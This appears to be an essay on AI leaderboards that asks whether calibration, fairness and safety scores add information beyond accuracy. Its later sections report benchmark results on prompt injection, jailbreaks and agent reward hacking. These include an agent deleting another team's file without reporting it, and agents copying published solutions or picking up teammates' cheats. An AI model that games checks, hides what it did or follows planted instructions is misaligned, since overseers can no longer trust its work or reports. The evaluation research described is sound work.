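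In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) looked for a relationship between accuracy and calibration in a far larger set of models. They measured the calibration of 117,702 convolutional networks, which came from 39,234 designs, each trained on three image datasets. Among the CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies above 90%, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but this pattern disappeared when the weaker networks from the same set were included.

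The correlation is stronger among the leaders, whereas range restriction would normally make it weaker. One likely reason is that well-trained networks are nearly certain of most of their answers, so their calibration error is close to a constant minus their accuracy, as on Humanity's Last Exam. Weaker networks vary more in confidence, which obscures this relationship.

Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers linked larger networks to poor calibration partly because of survivorship bias, since they rarely studied designs that performed badly. Among the networks Tao and colleagues tested, the effect of size depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse over the first few increases in size and then improved. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it kept getting worse, and widening a network raised ECE from 3% to 8%.

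They also found that a network's calibration rank on one dataset did little to predict its rank on another. Ranks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were uncorrelated across all the networks and negatively correlated among the 1,000 most accurate. So even where calibration doesn't follow accuracy, a calibration column based on a single test may add information about how a model behaves on that test but little about the model in general.

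Tao and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the networks' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling, a simple correction that Guo and colleagues recommend. It divides a model's raw scores by one number, chosen on examples with known answers, before converting them into probabilities. This doesn't change the most likely answer, so accuracy stays the same. A buyer who plans to use temperature scaling should compare models after applying it, and should check several bin sizes, because the corrected ranking at 500 bins barely resembled the one at 100.

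### What chat training changes

Chat assistants are trained in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which encourages calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain that if the model's probabilities for a whole group of likely texts were too high or too low, scaling them would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct them. In the second, developers train the model to give answers that people prefer, which does not encourage calibration in this way.

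Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models. Its correlation with accuracy was low in both groups, so chat training seems to have raised calibration error without making it track accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because chat models also differ from base models in other parts of their later training.

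### Stated confidence in recent models

Most users see the confidence a chat model writes but not its internal probabilities, and the two can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The main models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their written confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their internal probabilities for the same answers.

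These ranges could come from models that all state around 90% confidence whatever their accuracy, in which case calibration error would again add nothing beyond accuracy. But overconfidence varied between tasks, and was worst where the models were inaccurate and their probabilities were spread over several options. In those cases, the internal probabilities showed uncertainty that the written confidence left out.

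Some responses had no readable confidence, and the study averaged only over prompt wordings for which at least 80% of responses had one. A leaderboard that drops such responses without reporting it may score different models on different questions.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference between models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. It also found that models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. This suggests that a leaderboard would get more useful confidence scores by having models judge answers that don't appear to be their own.

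A more accurate model is not necessarily better at recognising its mistakes. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* tested eight chatbot versions on questions modelled on specialist exams. ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate, at 78.8% after an adjustment for guessing, but its confidence had a correlation of −0.09 with whether its answers were right. The less accurate ChatGPT-4, at 57.6%, had a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and the reported p-values imply only about a hundred questions per model, too few to rank the models by this skill. Still, ChatGPT-5's confidence is unlikely to have been a strong guide to its errors.

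Newer models still differ in how they use the confidence scale. *ConfidenceBench* found that more reasoning effort and larger size generally improved scores, but newer models were not always better. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was underconfident on all four types of question. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, though a single person is a weak baseline.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested leading models from six companies on questions that require finding evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90–100%. Its confidence averaged about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Across all the models, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%)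 had a confidence above 80%, and only 15 (9%) had a confidence below 50%.

The gap between GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence and its accuracy on these questions is 16 points, so its calibration error is at least that large. If a later version reached 96% accuracy and still stated 98% confidence on almost every answer, the gap would shrink to 2 points, but its confidence would be no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

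## Does equal performance across groups follow from overall accuracy?

A model with higher overall accuracy is not necessarily more accurate for every group of people. Researchers use "fairness" for at least three measurements, and each relates to accuracy differently. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. The gap is the difference between the model's highest and lowest group accuracy. A stereotype score measures how often a model's answers follow a common prejudice, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman. HELM's dialect-based fairness score is closest to worst-group accuracy.

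### A better model with a wider gap

Suppose a bank uses speech recognition on its phone line. Of its callers, 90% have the region's main accent and 10% have another one.

| Model | Accuracy, main accent | Accuracy, other accent | Overall accuracy | Gap | Error rate on other accent ÷ error rate on main accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 80% | 76% | 79.6% | 4 points | 1.2 |
| K | 95% | 85% | 94% | 10 points | 3 |

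K is more accurate than J for both groups, but the gap between the groups is wider with K. Callers with the less common accent are better off with K, as worst-group accuracy shows, while ranking by the gap would wrongly favor J for them. A developer could even close K's gap without helping anyone, by making K less accurate for the main accent.

The accuracy gap between two groups can also shrink while the ratio of their error rates grows. If a later version of K reached 98% and 92%, the difference would fall from 10 points to 6, but the ratio of error rates would rise from 3 to 4. Whether a leaderboard showed fairness improving or getting worse could therefore depend on which of the two measures it reported.

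Worst-group accuracy partly overlaps with overall accuracy because overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size. The overlap is weak when the group is small. A model with K's overall accuracy of 94% could get only 40% of the other accent's calls right if it made no mistakes on the rest. If the group made up 5% of callers, the model could get all of their calls wrong and still have 94% overall accuracy.

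### Worst-group accuracy in 10,000 models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They usually defined a group by a characteristic, such as sex, and the correct answer. In one set of clinical notes, the model predicts whether a patient will die, so the groups are men who died, men who survived, women who died and women who survived. Some groups are tiny. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the smallest has 506 of the 167,093 training images.

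A developer has to decide which version of a model to keep during training. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing without knowing which group each example belongs to. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each method lost, on average, compared with picking the version that was best for the worst group. Worst-class accuracy is the model's accuracy on the answer category, such as "ill" or "healthy", that it handles least well.

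| Dataset | Loss when choosing by overall accuracy | Loss when choosing by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| Clinical notes | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| Celebrity photographs | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| Online comments | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 10.2 | 2.4 |

Overall accuracy predicted performance for the worst-served group well on some datasets and poorly on others, and even the two X-ray collections differed. The losses on CheXpert also varied a lot from model to model. Worst-class accuracy is easy to report because it requires only the correct answers and no information about who the patients are.

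Yang and colleagues then checked which other metrics follow worst-group accuracy. Adjusted accuracy, which counts every group equally, and balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, both rose with it. Their definitions partly explain this, since both give small groups or classes more weight than overall accuracy does.

Worst-case precision fell as worst-group accuracy rose. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision for any class. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Model V flags 40 patients, of whom 30 are ill, so its precision for the disease is 75%. Model W flags 145, of whom 45 are ill, so it finds more of the ill patients, but its precision is only 31%.

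| Model | Accuracy on ill patients | Accuracy on healthy patients | Precision of its flags | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 60% | 98.9% | 75% | 97% |
| W | 90% | 89.5% | 31% | 89.5% |

A hospital couldn't sensibly choose between V and W from worst-class accuracy alone. W's is 89.5%, against 60% for V, but W has lower overall accuracy, and more than two thirds of its flags are false alarms. A hospital that follows up flags with a cheap second test would probably prefer W, and one that follows up with surgery would prefer V.

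Yang and colleagues also list expected calibration error among the metrics that fall as worst-group accuracy rises. Taken literally, this means calibration improves, since lower error is better, but they describe it as a trade-off, so the direction is unclear. Several other metrics had no consistent relationship with worst-group accuracy across datasets.

Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised accuracy for the worst-served group. Special training methods helped when the data contained a misleading cue or a rare class, but did little when a group was underrepresented and nothing when it was missing from the training data. The failures that Salaudeen and colleagues found on X-rays suggest that a hospital may need to check groups defined by illness as well as by age, sex or race.

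Within one model, fairness can also indicate which predictions are more likely to be accurate. *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025) measures how much each prediction changes when private details in a person's record are altered. Predictions that changed less tended to be more accurate. On eight of the 14 datasets, the predictions didn't depend on the private details, so only the other six can support this result. It could help a user decide which predictions to check, but it doesn't show that more accurate models are fairer.

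### One panel, three verdicts on fairness

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) tested 22 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. Their score estimates the smallest change an attacker would have to make to a picture to alter the model's answer. They averaged it separately for each class and found that models with higher overall scores had wider gaps between their most and least robust classes. "Cat" was the least robust class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models.

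Their figures for those 17 models support opposite conclusions about fairness, depending on the measure.

| Fairness measure | Correlation with average robustness score |
|---|---|
| Gap between the strongest and weakest class | 0.87 |
| Score of the weakest class | 0.96 |
| Gini coefficient (inequality between classes, relative to the average) | −0.80 |

As average robustness rises, the gap between classes widens, but the weakest class improves and relative inequality shrinks. Shah and colleagues call the model Wu2020 the fairest, with a gap of 0.11, and the model Augustin2020 the least fair, with a gap of 0.43. But Augustin2020's weakest class scores 0.218, higher than the 0.158 of Wu2020's strongest class.

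The scores also depend on how confident the models are. Shah and colleagues calculate robustness from how far a model's confidence in the right answer exceeds that in the next most likely one. A model that is more confident in every class gets a higher average score and a wider gap between classes without necessarily being harder to attack. In a standard attack test, Wu2020 and Augustin2020 are almost equally accurate, at 73.7% and 72.9%, although their average scores differ more than fourfold. Across the 17 models, the gap's correlation with accuracy under attack is about 0.55, so robustness is probably linked to wider class differences, but less strongly than it appears from the scores.

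On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gap hardly distinguishes the five models tested. It ranges from 1.13 to 1.23, close to the maximum of 1.25, because every model has some class with almost no robustness. A leaderboard would do better to show the weakest classes, or the share of classes below an acceptable level.

### Face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public leaderboards of face recognition algorithms that include fairness columns. Each algorithm scores the similarity of two photographs, and a score above a threshold counts as a match. A miss is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false match links photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

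In 2019, NIST reported on nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers, tested on more than 18 million images. Among algorithms that search a database for a matching face, NIST found that the most equitable also ranked among the most accurate. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, an industry group, says the report shows that higher accuracy means smaller differences between groups, and points to six suppliers with undetectable differences in false positives. NIST's finding doesn't establish that rule, because many accurate algorithms may be unfair even if all the fairest ones are accurate.

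NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the leading face recognition algorithms as very accurate but adds that their errors are generally spread unevenly across demographic groups. The differences are much larger for false matches than for misses. False matches are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though NIST notes exceptions.

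The leaderboard gives separate error rates for men and women from each of four birth regions. For the false alarm columns, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the database produce a false match. At that threshold, one algorithm's false alarm rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, roughly 40%. For another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times the rate for East European women.

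Some of the 200-fold difference comes from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore has more similar faces to match by mistake. Adjusting for these numbers cuts the difference to about 60-fold. In the rates NIST publishes with this adjustment, one algorithm falsely matches West African women about 4 times as often as East European women, and another about 60 times as often.

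The size of a gap also depends on which groups a tester compares. *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST researcher (Grother, 2026), gives results for one algorithm at a single threshold. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm falsely matched pairs of Ghanaian men about 15 times as often as pairs of Polish men. NIST's guide also covers women and other ages for the same algorithm, which falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 in 1 of every 72 comparisons, about 220 times the rate for young Polish men.

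The accuracy column can't show differences in false match rates between groups. For comparisons of two photographs, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes setting each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall false match rate, then measuring how often the algorithm misses. Two algorithms could therefore have identical miss rates even if one spreads its false matches evenly across groups and the other concentrates them in a few.

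Misses follow a different pattern. They depend heavily on photo quality, so poor lighting on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height can cause more misses for some groups. Which sex is missed more often can also change with age. Adult men are generally easier to recognise than adult women, but Grother reports that, ten years after young teenagers were first photographed, one algorithm missed 22.3% of the males and 15.5% of the females.

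False matches can do serious harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors, as of March 2026. NIST advises users to set the threshold so that the false match rate is acceptable even for the group where it is highest. An algorithm with a 60-fold gap in false match rates between groups then needs a much stricter threshold than one with a 4-fold gap, so it will miss more people, and its unfairness shows up as lower accuracy. Buyers who follow this advice should compare miss rates at those stricter thresholds, where the ranking may differ from the published one.

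Fairness and accuracy can still improve together over time. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and differences between groups are both falling among the newest algorithms that estimate age from a photograph. That is a reason to replace an old algorithm, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two new ones.

### Stereotyped answers

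Stereotype scores for language models can be strongly correlated with capability or nearly uncorrelated with it. Ren and colleagues calculated the correlation between a capability score and each of five stereotype scores, on which higher means less bias, across their panel of chat models.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid guessing when the text doesn't give the answer | −37.3% |
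| CrowS-Pairs | Show no preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Make similar decisions, for example on loans, for people of different ages, genders and races | 33.2% |
| Winogender | Work out whom a pronoun refers to, whatever its gender | 75.6% |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Find the answer when the text gives it | 76.8% |

BBQ appears twice because each kind of question has two versions. In the ambiguous version, a passage might describe an old man and a young man in a phone shop, and the question is which of them needed help setting up a phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds that the old man repairs phones for a living and the young man has never owned one, so the right answer is the young man. This version mostly tests reading comprehension,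 which improves with capability.

The disambiguated half exposes a model that always replies that nobody could tell, since that model would get a perfect score on the ambiguous questions and zero on the disambiguated ones. It can also reveal bias if a tester compares accuracy on questions where the answer fits a stereotype with accuracy on questions where it contradicts one. A model that does much better on the first kind is letting the stereotype override the text. Overall accuracy on the disambiguated half doesn't show this difference.

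Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported accuracy on the disambiguated half as a safety metric and presented higher scores as an improvement. This could easily lead readers to conclude that the model had become less prejudiced, when it might only have become better at reading. Ren and colleagues give a similar warning about Winogender, whose designers acknowledged that a good score doesn't prove a model is unbiased.

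The correlation for the ambiguous half is negative, so the more capable models tended to be slightly more biased. But with only 26 models, this correlation and the one for Discrim-Eval could both plausibly be zero, while the correlation for the disambiguated half is probably at least 0.5. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so anyone adding a bias column to a leaderboard now should recalculate the correlations with current models.

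## Do safety scores measure more than general capability?

Stereotype scores are a small part of what developers report as safety. Ren and colleagues also studied tests of alignment, ethics, truthfulness, oversight, resistance to attack and potential for misuse. The table gives each test's correlation with the capability score across the same 26 chat models, and higher scores again mean safer models. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, and their ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

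| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (oversight) | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Correct moral judgements about everyday situations | 82.2% |
| ANLI (robustness) | Correct reasoning about sentences written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 81.2% |
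| MT-Bench (alignment) | Good marks from a language model for replies in 80 conversations | 78.7% |
| GPQA (oversight) | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| AdvGLUE (robustness) | Correct answers to language questions with hostile edits | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena (alignment) | Users' votes over an anonymous rival's replies | 62.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests (robustness) | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get round the refusal | −28.4% to −42.8% |
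| MACHIAVELLI (ethics) | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy (ethics) | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (misuse) | Lack of knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

GPQA is a clear case of a knowledge test with a safety label. Its questions are very hard so that oversight researchers can test ways for people to get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment would measure how well the people did, but a model's accuracy on the questions measures only what the model knows.

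The alignment tests have a similar problem. Alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its operators intend, but MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how highly people, or a model judging in their place, rate the system's replies. People like knowledgeable replies, so more capable models score higher.

Supporters of alignment research argue that capability and "aimability" are different. A very able system could still pursue the wrong goal, for example by satisfying the letter of a request but not its intent. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't detect them. The correlations support this answer. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. The correlations are much weaker evidence for that, because two tests of what users like provide little information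 about a theory of what systems will pursue.

Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores also correlate with general capability, at 69.7% among base models, which have had no chat training. The correlation holds even though training on more web text also exposes a model to more myths.

They also estimated how much computation went into training 21 of the 26 chat models. Computation had correlations of 80% to 83% with the scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, so it predicted them about as well as capability did. A developer could probably raise all three scores by training a bigger model, without doing any work on safety.

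### Knowing what is right and doing it

Ren and colleagues suggest that capability may relate differently to scores on tests of moral knowledge and tests of moral conduct. ETHICS asks a model to judge whether something is acceptable. MACHIAVELLI puts the model in a game where it can seek power and harm other characters, and the sycophancy test checks whether it will abandon an answer to agree with the user. More capable models did better on the knowledge test and worse on the two conduct tests. The split is plausible, since people can pass an ethics exam and still behave badly, but it rests on only three benchmarks. Ren and colleagues advise measuring the correlation for each new test before relying on the split.

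The attack tests justify that advice. All of them try to make a model fail, and one could argue equally well that each measures a special kind of resilience. AdvGLUE consists of ordinary language questions edited with typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences, which were chosen because they fooled BERT and similar models. Scores on the edited questions had a 65.5% correlation with capability, compared with 61.7% for the original questions, so the edits did not separate the score from general capability. Scores on jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse, had weak negative correlations with capability.

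The same split appears among image classifiers. Ordinary accuracy correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, but at −41.8% with accuracy under deliberate changes to the pixels.

The choice of models affects the sign of that last figure. Ren and colleagues used 63 classifiers, all with adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues used 326 classifiers, mostly without it, and found a correlation of 0.44 between accuracy and the share of accuracy kept under attack. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, so a set of models with varying amounts of it will tend to show a trade-off, while a set of models mostly without it need not. The studies also score robustness differently, Ren and colleagues as an accuracy and Hesse and colleagues as a share.

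### When a lower score means a better model

WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, and a model gets a higher safety score for knowing less. Safety scores on its biology questions had a correlation of −87.5% with capability. Ren and colleagues regard such tests as safe from misleading use, because a company that trains a bigger model will get a worse score on them.

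For a leaderboard reader, though, the column is largely the capability ranking in reverse, since capability accounts for about 77% of the variation in it. It adds information when a model departs from the trend, for example because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. A leaderboard operator could report each model's distance from the trend, as Taori and colleagues do with effective robustness. The raw score still matters to a government that wants to know how much dangerous knowledge a model has, whatever its rank.

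MACHIAVELLI is a weaker case. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.499 is compatible with a true value between about −0.74 and −0.14. Ren and colleagues also note that scores differed little between models, so the column would barely distinguish them even if it were independent of capability.

### Limits of the argument

All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. The results for GPQA, QuALITY and ETHICS will probably hold for current models, because capability means answering hard questions correctly. Sycophancy and jailbreak resistance depend more on post-training, and post-training methods change quickly.

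Researchers also choose which tests go into the capability score. Ren and colleagues counted GPQA as a safety test, but other researchers use it to measure capability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the company's current index, including a version of Humanity's Last Exam and command-line tasks. None of the nine is among the twelve tests in Ren and colleagues' capability score. A safety score could be unrelated to academic knowledge and still correlate closely with skill at long practical tasks.

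A safety property can be real even if it correlates highly with general capability. A model that understands people's situations better may make better moral judgements, and users benefit from that even if it results from scale alone. Ren and colleagues accept this, but their advice to put research effort elsewhere assumes the trend will continue, which a correlation can't guarantee. Developers with large budgets may also spend more on safety training, in which case bigger models would look safer partly because of that training.

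### Four tests of safe agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether one safety score can replace another when a developer is choosing a model to run as an agent. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 or 2025.

- **R-Judge** gives the model 571 records of what other agents did, and the model labels each one safe or unsafe.
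- **InjecAgent** hides instructions in the material an agent reads while working, and measures how often the agent ignores them.
- **AgentHarm** asks the agent to carry out 44 harmful tasks with several steps.
- **AgentDojo** also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models have scores on it, too few for any conclusion.

Eighteen models completed the first three. Five of them illustrate how much the rankings differ. Specificity on R-Judge is the share of safe records that a model labels safe.

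| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral Nemo (Mistral) | 0.80 (5th) | 0.34 (16th) | 0.35 (15th) |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

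Noise in the questions is unlikely to explain why the tests disagree. Wang and colleagues split each test in half at random many times, and the halves agreed closely, with reliabilities of at least 0.96. The tests disagree because recognising danger in a record, ignoring a planted instruction and declining a harmful job are different skills, so a buyer who sees a single "agent safety" column needs to know which skill it measures.

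Llama 3.1 8B may rank first partly because it is less capable. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The model gave usable output on only 116 of InjecAgent's 300 items, and Wang and colleagues excluded unusable output from the InjecAgent score. Counting it as falling for the attack would have lowered the model's score from 0.32 to 0.12, while counting it as safe would have raised the score to 0.74. Weaker models gave more unusable output, so the rule for handling it could by itself change how closely a safety score follows capability.

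### A score that rewards always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (here, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which almost never labeled a safe record unsafe, scored only 0.702.

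Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, gives 0.5 to a program that always gives the same answer. It is the better measure, and it also tracks knowledge more closely. Across 20 models, it correlated with MMLU at 0.71, while specificity, the accuracy on safe records, correlated at 0.16. But Ren and colleagues' warning about low correlations applies here, because a program that always answers "safe" would get perfect specificity. Choosing among R-Judge's measures by low correlation with capability would therefore favor specificity, even though a program can get a perfect score on it without reading the records.

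### Small panels and false trade-offs

Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm across seven models. Models that declined harmful tasks also seemed to flag safe cases as dangerous. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between specificity and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20.

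With 18 models, the near-zero correlation is still quite uncertain. Removing one developer's models at a time gave values from −0.22 to 0.39. Ren and colleagues tested only 26 models, so their moderate correlations deserve similar caution.

### Predicting behaviour outside the benchmark

Wang and colleagues also tested incremental validity. They combined MMLU and GPQA into a knowledge score, then checked whether each safety benchmark predicted three other outcomes after controlling for that score. The table gives the partial correlations, with the correlation for knowledge alone in the first row.

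| Score | Success at customer service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alone | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

None of the safety scores added detectable information about task success. This doesn't count against them as safety scores, since a test that predicted success at customer service would seem to be measuring ability. But the study could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more, and it had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a true value of 0.4, so moderate correlations may well exist.

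The clear exception is AgentHarm, which had a partial correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, but they use different tasks and scoring methods, and knowledge predicts almost nothing about the outcome. AgentHarm thus gives a buyer information about harmful compliance that an accuracy column doesn't. The amount is less certain, because when Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models, the plausible range for the correlation ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models also had no usable AgentHarm result. Any scores they might have had would leave the correlation at 0.46 or higher, but with the least favourable ones, the plausible range would include zero.

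They later enlarged the panel for the second and third outcomes to about 40 models, including some from 2026. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, while the correlation between knowledge and jailbreak resistance rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. Still, Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 between capability and jailbreak resistance, so even the sign of a correlation from an older panel may not hold for current models.

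### The developer's share

Models with similar knowledge scores can behave very differently. Among the more knowledgeable models in the larger panel, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

After accounting for knowledge, much of the remaining difference in safety scores is associated with the model's developer. Wang and colleagues studied 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each, and removed the part of each safety score that knowledge predicted. The developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation for blackmail and leaks, and 57% for jailbreaks.

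The link between knowledge and safety also varied by developer. Knowledge correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaks at 0.59 among OpenAI's eight models and 0.71 among Anthropic's five. Among Mistral's four, the safety ranking was the exact reverse of the knowledge ranking. Each group is too small to prove much, but the pattern suggests that a weak correlation across a whole panel of models can come from strong trends within developers that cancel out.

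Wang and colleagues don't claim that developers' safety work causes the gap, since their knowledge score may miss other abilities. Whatever the cause, buyers already know who developed a model, so a jailbreak column is most useful to them when a model's score differs from those of the developer's other models.

### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, which is cheating to complete a task or satisfy its automatic checks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting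 the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

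These nine models are too few to show whether cheating is related to capability. A correlation of −0.5 across nine models would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.25. Cheating rates did fall between generations, from 14.1% to 4.1% for Claude Opus and from 62.8% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash to less than 20% for every Gemini 4 model. So part of the ranking may reflect release date, as Zhu found for ability scores.

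The test can separate the top of the table from the bottom, but not models with similar scores. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly spans the gap between GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%), whose rates are also uncertain. The ranking also changes with the kind of safety tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

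In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. According to *最新安全评估报告*, by the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's, the opposite of the order at the top of Gray Swan's table, although the models and tasks were different. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model and not only on how capable the model is.

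Cheating can also distort the accuracy column. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every run audited. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average to 26.1% and cut one model's pass rate to about a fifth of what it had been. On a test like this, a model can climb the leaderboard by cheating more, so a buyer needs the cheating rate to interpret the headline accuracy.

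The cheating rate also depends on the instructions. Kouremetis found that increasingly strict warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more after a warning. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A tester who runs agents one at a time could therefore measure a low cheating rate for a model that cheats often in a team.

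## Do models that know more also invent less and lie less?

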